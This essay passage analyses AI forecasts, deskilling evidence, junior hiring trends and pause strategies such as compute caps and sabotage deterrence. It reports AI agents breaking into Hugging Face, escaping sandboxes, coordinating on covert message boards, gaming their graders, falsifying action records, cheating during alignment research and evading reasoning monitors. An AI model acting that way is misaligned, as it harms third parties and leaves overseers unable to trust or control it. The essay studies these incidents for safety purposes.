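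### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. On the measures that could be quantified, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, during 2027. At 65% of that speed, the transition would take about eighteen months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The grading supports the group's forecasts of what leads up to the transition, but nobody can yet test how long the transition takes.

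Metaculus forecasters have predicted weakly general AI too early at least once. Their median was October 2025 when a trader created the market on weak AGI. That date passed, and a year later the median was still about ten months away. A small gap in ability can cause a delay like this, because the question requires one system to meet every condition, including the video game.

Naam argues that both *AI 2027* and the group's later forecasts rest on benchmark trends that greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Comparing how well each side predicted benchmark scores can't settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores. But it notes that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much can be inferred from such scores about progress towards human-level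 AI, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by more than a decade about when AI will match people.

### The lengths these forecasts imply

Machines have probably already entered the near-human period in AI research, so a forecast of when it ends is enough to estimate how much remains. For forecasts that give only an end date, the table counts from 2026. The resulting estimates are much longer than most of the others, partly because the people surveyed expect slower progress and partly because they had to forecast when machines will master the last task or occupation.

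| Forecast | What it measures | Implied length | What the length assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder to top-expert AI | about 1 year | The period begins with parity in coding, and the medians can be subtracted |
| *AI 2027*, slowed to 65% of its pace | Full coding automation to superintelligence | about 1.5 years | The whole scenario slows by the same proportion |
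| Metaculus, direct forecast, October 2026 | Weakly general AI to superintelligence | 2 years 4 months | The time after parity is short |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder to top-expert AI | about 3 years | The same as for Kokotajlo |
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | about 3 years | His model of the research feedback loop is right |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI to general AI | 3 years 2 months | The medians can be subtracted, and the tests mark the start and end of the period |
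| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI to general AI | 4 years 2 months | The same as for October |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2026 to machines better at every task | about 21 years | Researchers' views from 2023 still hold |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2026 to AGI | about 24 years | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2026 to machines better at every occupation | about 90 years | Respondents distinguished correctly between tasks and occupations |

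## What can go wrong while machines are almost as capable as people?

Machines that are almost as capable as people can do harm by themselves, such as breaking into another company's servers, but they aren't reliable enough to leave unsupervised. People also start to depend on them and may stop practising their own skills. Much weaker machines aren't capable enough to create either hazard.

### Agents that leave their instructions behind

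In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

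OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within five days. About 700 joined the attack.

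Most of these agents had tasks that they couldn't do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Most gained nothing from the attack, because they already had an answer that the program would have accepted. They kept going because they wrongly believed that it also checked how they had got the answer.

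The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the cheating research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. OpenAI traces part of this to training. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access and were rewarded for it.

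The agents were capable enough to break into a company. They recognised that this was wrong but did it anyway, and they didn't see that it was pointless. The agents that reasoned the longest did most of the damage, so more capable agents wouldn't necessarily have been safer and might have done more.

Running many copies of an agent makes even rare misbehaviour almost certain to happen at least once. If each of N agents has a probability p of departing from its instructions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 10,000 and there are 30,000 agents, the chance is 95%. In July the agents could also share what they found, so hundreds of them benefited from a few discoveries.

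OpenAI could redact Wijk and colleagues' account, although they say the company removed nothing important without a note in the text. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training. Because the safeguards were weaker in this test, we can't infer from it how often agents would misbehave in public products.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

The usual protection against unreliable machines is a person who checks their work. The share of answers that are wrong and that nobody catches is

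missed errors = e · (1 − c)

where e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of errors that the person catches. Suppose that a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Then 1% of all answers are wrong and uncaught. If a better machine is wrong only 2% of the time, but the supervisor now trusts it and catches only 40% of the errors, the figure is 1.2%. The machine has become five times as reliable and the results are slightly worse.

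Supervisors also get less practice at catching errors. Someone who checks 50 answers a day sees five errors daily at a 10% error rate, but only about one a month at 0.1%. The agents at OpenAI also made checking harder by experimenting with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications, apparently meant to deceive the scoring program rather than people.

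Whole teams can stop understanding the work they supervise. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own software "cognitive debt", according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). A company whose agents write most of its code could have many skilled programmers but none who knows how the product works.

### What happens to unaided skill

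People can't catch errors in work they no longer understand, so it matters whether using AI weakens their abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects the main trials, in which researchers gave some participants access to AI and later compared how all of them performed without it.

| What people did | Sample | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practised school mathematics with a chatbot that gave answers | about 1,000, including the next row | 17% lower exam scores |
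| Practised school mathematics with a chatbot that gave hints | same trial | no detectable loss |
| Used AI assistance in several trials | 1,222 | about 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot | 120 | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Studied with an AI assistant, then took a supervised test | 211 | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Practised empathic communication while AI assessed them | 968 | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

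In the mathematics trial, the chatbot that gave answers raised scores on practice problems by 48%, so the students appeared to be learning well until they lost access to it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%. In another trial, professional software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library didn't finish significantly faster than engineers who worked without it, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

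The results depend on how much of the thinking people leave to the AI. People tended to keep what they had learned if they asked the AI for explanations, but not if they asked for finished answers. However, the trials assigned only whether people had a tool or which type they got, and let them choose how to use it. More motivated people may have been more likely to ask for explanations, which would make that habit look more useful than it is. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population, because the trials are small and the companies with data on millions of users don't measure what those users can do without AI.

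*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment with the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who hadn't asked, but weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask. The clearer result is that people's scores with help overstated how well they did afterwards. A manager who judged staff by their assisted work would likewise overestimate how well they could work without help.

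The best-known study of this kind, and one of the weakest, is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool while the researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different places on the scalp are linked, and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who gave up ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers took as a sign of disengagement.

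Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on* that the study needed about 159 participants. They add that lower connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or attention rather than less thinking. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help builds up a mental debt. The researchers who ran the study say on its website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that their participants came from a few neighbouring institutions and that the findings may not apply to other tasks. The study is reasonable evidence that people remember little of an essay ChatGPT helped them write, but it provides almost no evidence about lasting damage.

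*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses a much larger data set, following 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, practice patterns that suggested heavy reliance on AI went with slower improvement. Among those who reached a major university contest, where AI is forbidden, a shift towards the same patterns went with better results. This is probably a selection effect, because the contest admits only people who have acquired the skill and so excludes those who let AI practise for them. Exams without AI can therefore identify who has learned a skill, but they don't prevent others from failing to learn it.

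### Colonoscopy with and without the machine

The best field evidence comes from experienced doctors. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that medical AI reduces doctors' skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use. Across 1,443 examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in the patients or the season could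 explain some of the fall. Other colonoscopy data suggest the opposite effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors learn from the software.

Even if the Polish result is right, patients could still gain overall. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with the software and 46.6% without it. If the software raises detection by 12.5 percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a clinic's overall detection rate rises as long as it uses the software in more than about a third of examinations. This comparison is rough because it combines results from different hospitals and patients, but it shows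 that dependence does harm when the machine is unavailable or fails on a case that the doctor would once have caught alone.

### Fewer beginners

Experts can lose their skills, and beginners who never get a job don't acquire them. Companies usually give beginners the simpler tasks, which AI can do first. If companies then hire fewer beginners, they may later run short of experts while they still need people for the difficult work.

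Employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their less-exposed peers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

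Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. We would expect this if AI can replace what beginners know but not yet what experts know. Hiring fewer beginners is also a problem for the future, because beginners get tacit knowledge by working next to experts.

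The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have more reason to choose someone experienced. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries between 2017 and 2025. The occupations exposed to AI are mostly the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so a study that measures only one kind of exposure may attribute the other's effect to it. Each kind predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are juniors when it is measured alone. When both are included, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

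The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, which Temple University (2026) summarises, finds that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, and no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

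But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, and it kept widening through mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work wouldn't predict. Peter Cappelli, who studies employment and dislikes what remote work does to junior staff, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's measures of remote work are "very indirect". Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

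The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks that are easier to give to a machine. The evidence so far supports a real decline in junior hiring, but we don't know how much of it is due to AI. AI's share matters because employers can learn to train people remotely, whereas AI will probably take over more of the beginners' tasks each year.

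A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Suppose training an expert takes ten years, experts then work for thirty, and the number of people starting out falls permanently by 19%. The supply of experts doesn't change for the first ten years. It is about 6% smaller after twenty years and the full 19% smaller after forty. If machines match experts within three years, there will be no shortage, though the young people who couldn't find work will still have suffered.

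### The case that the period is useful

The opposite view is that people should welcome the near-human period. Second Thoughts discusses learning from recoverable failures in the years just after parity, but the point applies at least as well to the years before. Nobody can fully test safeguards for highly capable agents until such agents exist. If machines jumped from harmless to far more capable than humans, people might not recover from the first serious failure.

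The Hugging Face incident fits this view, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The agents obtained some private data, but OpenAI says they didn't affect its customers or products. The company learned that its models could cooperate without permission and that its training had rewarded bad habits. It locked away the model most responsible, delayed some training and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning.

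A small failure is useful only if it reaches somebody who understands it, though, and OpenAI didn't make full use of its earlier warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed that agents were leaving such messages and accessing the internet without permission. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed a known route and rebuilt the affected service, but the people running the response didn't know what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and agents soon had a new message board. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

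METR wants independent researchers to find out what caused such behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The investigators could reconstruct the agents' goals because the agents wrote down their reasoning and made little effort to falsify it, even while they tried to falsify records of their actions. If later models hide their reasoning as well, people will learn much less from their failures.

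### Putting the machines to work on safety

Almost-human machines might also help with alignment research, the work of making AI behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

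The researchers measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test has closed 75% of its gap to a score of 1.0. For each fault, the researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

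For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on every fault. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison also favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the results not as a direct comparison but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods cheaply (at about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher) and people refine them.

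Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own large models. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one, at least when it can test whether it has succeeded.

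That condition limits the result, because many of the most important faults may have no test. They are rare, new or hard for people to recognise. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers are most dangerous on such problems, where people's flawed judgement would let mistakes through. For now, machines can help most with the part of safety research that people can already measure. The agents in this study also sometimes cheated. A monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warns that it might not catch cheating by future models.

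### Which hazards need time, and which need speed

People lose more skill the longer the period lasts. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this loss as a debt that grows each time a person accepts work from AI that she couldn't have reproduced, checked or corrected herself, and shrinks only when she practises without help. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a cycle among students, in which delegating work weakens their ability and weaker ability leads them to delegate more. Neither paper shows how fast this happens. The Polish doctors' results suggest that a few months may be enough to weaken an existing skill, while a missing generation of experts would take more than a decade to have an effect.

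The longer this period lasts, the more agents will be at work and the more chances they will have to misbehave, but developers will also have more time to correct the causes. Rapid progress shortens that time. In the Hugging Face case, 15 weeks passed between the agents' first message and OpenAI's published explanation. With the same delay, a model generation lasting a year would leave developers 37 weeks to apply the lessons before the next one, a six-month generation would leave 11 weeks, and a four-month generation about two. Competition between companies and between states adds to the pressure to move on before the repairs are complete.

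How much machines can help with safety research also depends on timing. Agents that can fix measurable faults are useful as soon as they exist, but people still have to invent tests for faults that nobody can yet measure. People would have less time to do this if machines left the near-human range quickly.

The worst combination may be a long period with a sudden end. People would have had years to lose their skills and stop training beginners, and would then need their best judgement to oversee machines that had just become more capable than they were. Much of that decline is avoidable. In the mathematics trial, a model lowered exam scores when it gave answers, but the same model did no detectable harm when the researchers' instructions led it to give hints instead.

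## Could people choose to prolong the period?

Companies and governments could in principle hold AI just below human level for years if people wanted more time to prepare, since no developer has to train its next model. Whether this pause would last depends mostly on what each developer expects the others to do.

### The race as a game

Suppose developers A and B both have AI just below human level, and each must choose whether to stop there or continue. The payoffs in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

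| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather both stop (3 each) than both continue (2 each). But A does better by continuing, whether B stops (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

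According to Aguirre, companies want to continue because one that could automate most labour might capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and governments want to continue because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Each also believes that it would use the power better than the others would, so losing the race seems irresponsible as well as harmful to its own interests.

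A penalty for continuing could change a developer's choice. If fines, lawsuits or an attack by a rival lowered a developer's payoff from continuing by more than one point, stopping would be better whatever the other developer did.

A change of belief could also help. Aguirre argues that superhuman AI would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. If the developers agreed, and so valued continuing alone at 2 instead of 4, each would want to stop as long as the other did. But each would still continue if it expected the other to continue, so they would need some way to check on each other.

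Checking matters even more when developers face the same choice repeatedly, because each can respond to a broken pause by resuming its own work. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p that the race is still open, and that a developer needs k rounds to notice that its rival has cheated. The cheat gains a point per round until the other notices and loses a point per round afterwards. Keeping the pause is then the better choice if

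p^k ≥ 1/2

A pause is much easier to sustain when developers detect cheating quickly. If they notice it after one round, p must be at least 0.5, but if they need four rounds, the minimum rises to 0.84.

By the same formula, just below human level seems a bad place to stop. If one more advance might give a developer a lead nobody could overcome, the race could end before its rival could respond, so p would be low. Stopping much earlier would leave a margin for undetected cheating.

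A pause is also harder to keep with more participants. If six developers each independently have a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all six do is 53%. With twenty developers, it is 12%.

### Why a pause may weaken with time

As AI gets cheaper to build, more companies and governments can afford to build it. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold during a two-year pause, and many more of them can then reach that capability.

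Nobody knows precisely how fast software improves. Estimates in the studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and how long a pause remains effective depends greatly on the actual rate.

| Yearly fall in computing needs | Fall over two years | Later cost of a $1 billion training run | Life of a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | $444 million | about 11 years |
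| 3-fold | 9-fold | $111 million | about 4 years |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | $10 million | 2 years |

The costs are calculated with a constant price for computing power. The last column shows how long it would take before developers could legally build a dangerous system if the law limited the computing power used in training. The system is assumed to need 100 times the limit on the day the limit takes effect. To keep working, the limit would have to fall as software improved.

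Pausing could also make later progress more abrupt, because unused computing power would pile up. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling each year through a two-year pause, and software efficiency also tripled each year, a developer who resumed could have 81 times as much effective compute as before the pause. One training run might take its AI through most of the remaining near-human period.

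This calculation probably underestimates how well a thorough pause would work, because such a pause would also stop the large experiments that Erdil thinks software progress depends on. Governments could also limit chip production, though this would be much harder to agree on than a pause in training.

The time would also be useful. Two years is about seven times as long as OpenAI took to explain the Hugging Face incident after its first signs. Researchers could fix the training that leads to such incidents, and legislators could set up inspections that would still work once more developers could build dangerous systems. If nobody set up such institutions during the pause, it would end with cheaper AI, more competitors and the same incentives to race.

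### Aguirre's limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre wants governments to prevent AI from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *At the threshold*, a chapter of his essay, he defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and tasks, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. A Go program is highly intelligent in this sense but narrow. A chatbot can be general and intelligent but depend on a person to direct it, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Only humans now have high levels of all three. Aguirre would let developers build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination, which he thinks could deliver most of what people want from AI, including faster science and better medicine.

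Aguirre proposes four kinds of rule:

- Companies would measure and report all the computing power that they use to train and run AI models, with technical methods to verify the figures.
- Governments would set hard caps on computing power. Caps on training would limit how capable a system could become, and caps on operation would limit how fast it could work. Security features inside AI chips would help enforce both.
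- Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from this liability.
- The most capable systems would need strong guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or released them. Weaker systems would face lighter rules.

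In the game, liability and the caps make continuing less attractive, while the reporting rules make cheating easier to detect. Aguirre thinks enforcement is practical because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips. He compares the limits to government limits on nuclear weapons and eugenics. The AI limits need not be permanent, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide when to lift them, after it has learned how to do so safely.

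This would deliberately keep machines in the cognitive ditch, by the strict standard of "full" AGI. They could be far better than people at many things but still lack the combination that would let them replace people.

One objection is that a general and intelligent tool may be very easy to turn into the kind of agent Aguirre wants to forbid. Aguirre notes in his own chapter that developers can make language models into agents by adding "wrappers", software that lets a model take actions and work through a plan. He estimated a 90% chance that known techniques of this kind would bring agency up to human level, and a 5% chance that doing so would take new research.

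Caps on training wouldn't prevent this, because people can add the layer afterwards. Aguirre describes several cycles of AI improvement. Better hardware takes years and new models take one to two years, but systems that build their own tools might improve within days or weeks. His caps on operation matter more for these fast cycles. The caps would still be hard to set, since the same amount of computing power could run a million harmless chatbots or one dangerous group of agents.

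The proposal has also become harder to adopt since Aguirre published it in March 2025. At the time, AI was weak at acting independently, and he was mostly asking companies not to build something. By late 2026 companies were selling agents, so strict limits on autonomy would mean withdrawing products that people use and that developers rely on for their own research. He could reply that today's agents aren't autonomous, general and intelligent enough to count, but regulators would then need to measure all three properties well enough to recognise a system that did, and existing tests can't reliably do this.

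### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a scheme that relies less on trust. States would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

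Mowshowitz explains that the threats range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe something like this is already the default. The most ambitious training runs will need huge facilities that are hard to hide, and any rival could disrupt them.

They want states to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing which projects are acceptable and in what order rivals would escalate. States would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one needn't kill many people, and allow AI-assisted inspections. They would control access to AI chips and advanced models, much as they control access to nuclear materials, and produce more chips at home.

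Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer this to an agreed moratorium because states cannot reliably verify that others have stopped. They also reject a secret national project to build superintelligence first, because rivals would probably discover it and respond.

Deterrence adds an expected penalty to the payoff for continuing:

expected penalty = d · w · s · c

Here d is the probability that a rival detects the project, w is the probability that it is then willing to attack, s is the probability that the attack succeeds, and c is how much the developer loses if it does. If all three probabilities are 80%, their product is about 51%. The penalty must exceed one point in the example game, so the developer would have to lose about two points from a successful attack, which is half the value of continuing alone.

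Mowshowitz doubts every part of this. A state might not recognise that its rival was close to superintelligence, since the threshold is much less clear than for a nuclear bomb. Even if it did, it might not risk war over a danger that many of its leaders considered speculative. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would do enough to stop it. For deterrence to work, each state must believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, that they would attack, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war.

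An attack may also do too little damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect well-resourced sabotage to delay a project by months. Mowshowitz isn't confident of even that, because developers keep backups. He also expects sabotage to get harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors. Missile strikes could do more damage, but they might start a nuclear war.

MAIM has an important advantage over Aguirre's scheme because it could work between governments that distrust each other, provided that each could see what the other was building. But it targets bids for superintelligence and leaves states free to compete up to that point. If AI research goes from parity to supremacy as quickly as Cotra expects, rivals would have to notice a bid, agree on what it meant and act within months, and even successful sabotage might add only a few more months. MAIM might therefore delay superintelligence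 without prolonging the near-human period much.

### What companies promised in 2026

Events in 2026 tested how much restraint developers would accept while racing each other. In February Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, charges that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

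As the game predicts, a developer without a lead keeps the freedom to continue, because it would lose most by stopping alone. But at most one developer can be well ahead of all the others. If every company agreed to pause only when it was well ahead, the leader might pause until its rivals caught up, and then no company would have to stop.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used teams of agents to test its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet. After fixing the flaws and improving its monitoring, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, which it announced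 three weeks later. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had also barred internet access.

The pause shows that a leading company will stop for a specific security problem that it believes it can fix. It's much weaker evidence that a company would stop for years because its models were becoming too capable. OpenAI chose when to pause and what repair would be sufficient, and no outside body had to approve the restart. At the recent growth rate of 12- to 15-fold a year, effective compute increases by only about 8% in 11 days, so the company lost little ground to competitors by stopping.

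OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut.

The replacement was more capable, but its safety results were mixed. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.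 Delaying a release protects the public from one model's faults, but it doesn't prolong the near-human period if the company continues to develop a stronger one.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the only step Anthropic took without waiting for anyone else was to promise outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company.

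Anthropic has begun to carry this out. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The evaluators are supposed to watch models develop during training, talk to employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

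Evaluators with this kind of access could make a future pause much easier to sustain. If every leading developer had them, each could learn within weeks that a rival had resumed a forbidden training run, instead of finding out when the rival released its next product. But evaluators can only report what they find, and having them in place gives nobody the power to stop a training run. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

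Meanwhile, Anthropic was speeding up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR was studying the company's pace when Amodei made his appeal. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, so Amodei's essay had not yet slowed his own company. His appeal may still have been sincere, because a developer in the game can honestly prefer that everyone stop and still continue until the others agree.

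Calvin also lists Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with examples of Anthropic holding back at its own expense, such as delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Some of these choices probably cost Anthropic revenue. But its purchases of computing power matter more for its future pace, and leaving the chips idle during a pause would be expensive.

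Amodei published a second essay by early December. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a broad federal override of state laws and lists five elements that he thinks any effective AI law must include. Amodei also argues that Anthropic can influence rivals by showing that responsible practices are possible, which he calls a "race to the top". He now accepts that a company can do this from second place. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei's essay makes proposals to legislators and doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular speed.

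### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

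The accord initially had no timetable. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
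- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by the same date to review compliance.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

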